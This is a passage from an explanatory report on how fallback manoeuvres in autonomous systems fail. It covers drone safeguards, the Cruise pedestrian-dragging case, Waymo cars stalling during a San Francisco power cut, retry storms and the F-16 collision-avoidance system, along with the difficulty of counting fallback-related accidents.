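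Some of the other recommendations do not account for whether people are below. If the drone is likely to lose its navigation, landing immediately takes priority over returning to a prepared site. That is sensible over an empty field, but landing in a crowd could cause the casualty the system is meant to prevent.

A separate unit, Safeguard, provides some protection by calculating five times a second where the drone would fall if it lost all power, and warning the system before that point could lie outside the permitted area. Cutting the power therefore remains a last resort, as long as the permitted area contains nobody a falling drone could hurt. Ancel and colleagues also deal with missing data. If a program stops receiving fresh measurements, it reports that it has no valid recommendation instead of continuing to use old measurements.

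### What each fallback assumed

The cases differ in almost every technical detail, but each fallback depended on an assumption that its designers could have stated in a sentence.

| Fallback | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise: pull over after a side impact | Nobody is under the car | The car dragged a pedestrian |
| Waymo: wait for a person to confirm | Someone will answer soon | Cars blocked streets |
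| Remote driving: brake when the link fails | Following traffic can stop in time | Unsafe in a simulation |
| Computing service: send the request again | The failure is brief and the service has capacity to spare | Retries prolong the outage |
| F-16: roll upright and pull up | The terrain map is right and the pilot would already have acted | Saves, including the one in Arizona |

The Cruise car could have checked the assumption behind its manoeuvre. Its sensors had evidence of where the pedestrian was, and remote staff could have looked. A precaution before the fallback, such as a pause of a few seconds, would have given the staff time to look.

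Waymo's assumption was about what other cars would be doing at the same moment, which no sensor on the car can measure. Retries have the same problem, because a program resending a request cannot tell how many others are doing so. Such fallbacks need system-wide controls, such as a cap on retries or an alert when requests rise. Designers also have to test them under the load that occurs when most users or vehicles need the fallback at once.

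The F-16's fallback acts only when the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly crash, so even a rough manoeuvre is an improvement. The other fallbacks lack this advantage. A car that stops at a dark signal would probably have crossed safely, so small drawbacks such as a delay can outweigh the benefit of stopping.

### Accidents that nobody counts

Official reports can omit the fallback altogether. Cruise had to report the accident to NHTSA within one day and again within ten, and according to Koopman neither report mentioned that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Anyone relying on them would have classified the case as a collision that a human driver had caused, followed by a successful emergency stop. Tandon and colleagues make nearly the opposite mistake by blaming the additional harm on the car's sudden stop, when the movement after the stop caused it.

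Even simple totals differ between sources. The investigation report that Cruise filed describes the accident as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. NHTSA later counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or different kinds of driving. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars during the San Francisco power cut. SFMTA found at least four incidents and considered that an undercount, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

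The rate of rare events is also uncertain even when every event is counted. Cruise estimated that its software fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles when the accident happened. The chance of at least one such event by then was 39% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and 5% if it was one per 100 million. The accident therefore favours the pessimistic end of Cruise's range, but a single event cannot narrow the rate much. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with any rate from about one per million miles to one per 200 million.

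Exposure data is also often missing for stopped cars. According to earlier work cited by Kröger and Brettin, judging a minimal risk condition requires knowing how often cars stop, how dangerous their positions are and how readily they start moving again. Waymo disclosed how many long stops its cars made during the power cut, but not how long each one lasted or where it happened. SFMTA has asked the Commission to make these details public and wants companies to rehearse emergencies with the city.

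Records of stops could help measure the harm that stops cause, but not the harm they prevent. When a car waits at a dark junction and nothing happens, no record can show whether it would have hit someone if it had driven on. The F-16 is an exception because its system intervenes so late that investigators can be fairly sure what would have happened otherwise. To measure the harm that cautious stops prevent, researchers would have to reconstruct many of them in a simulator, let the car continue, and count the collisions.
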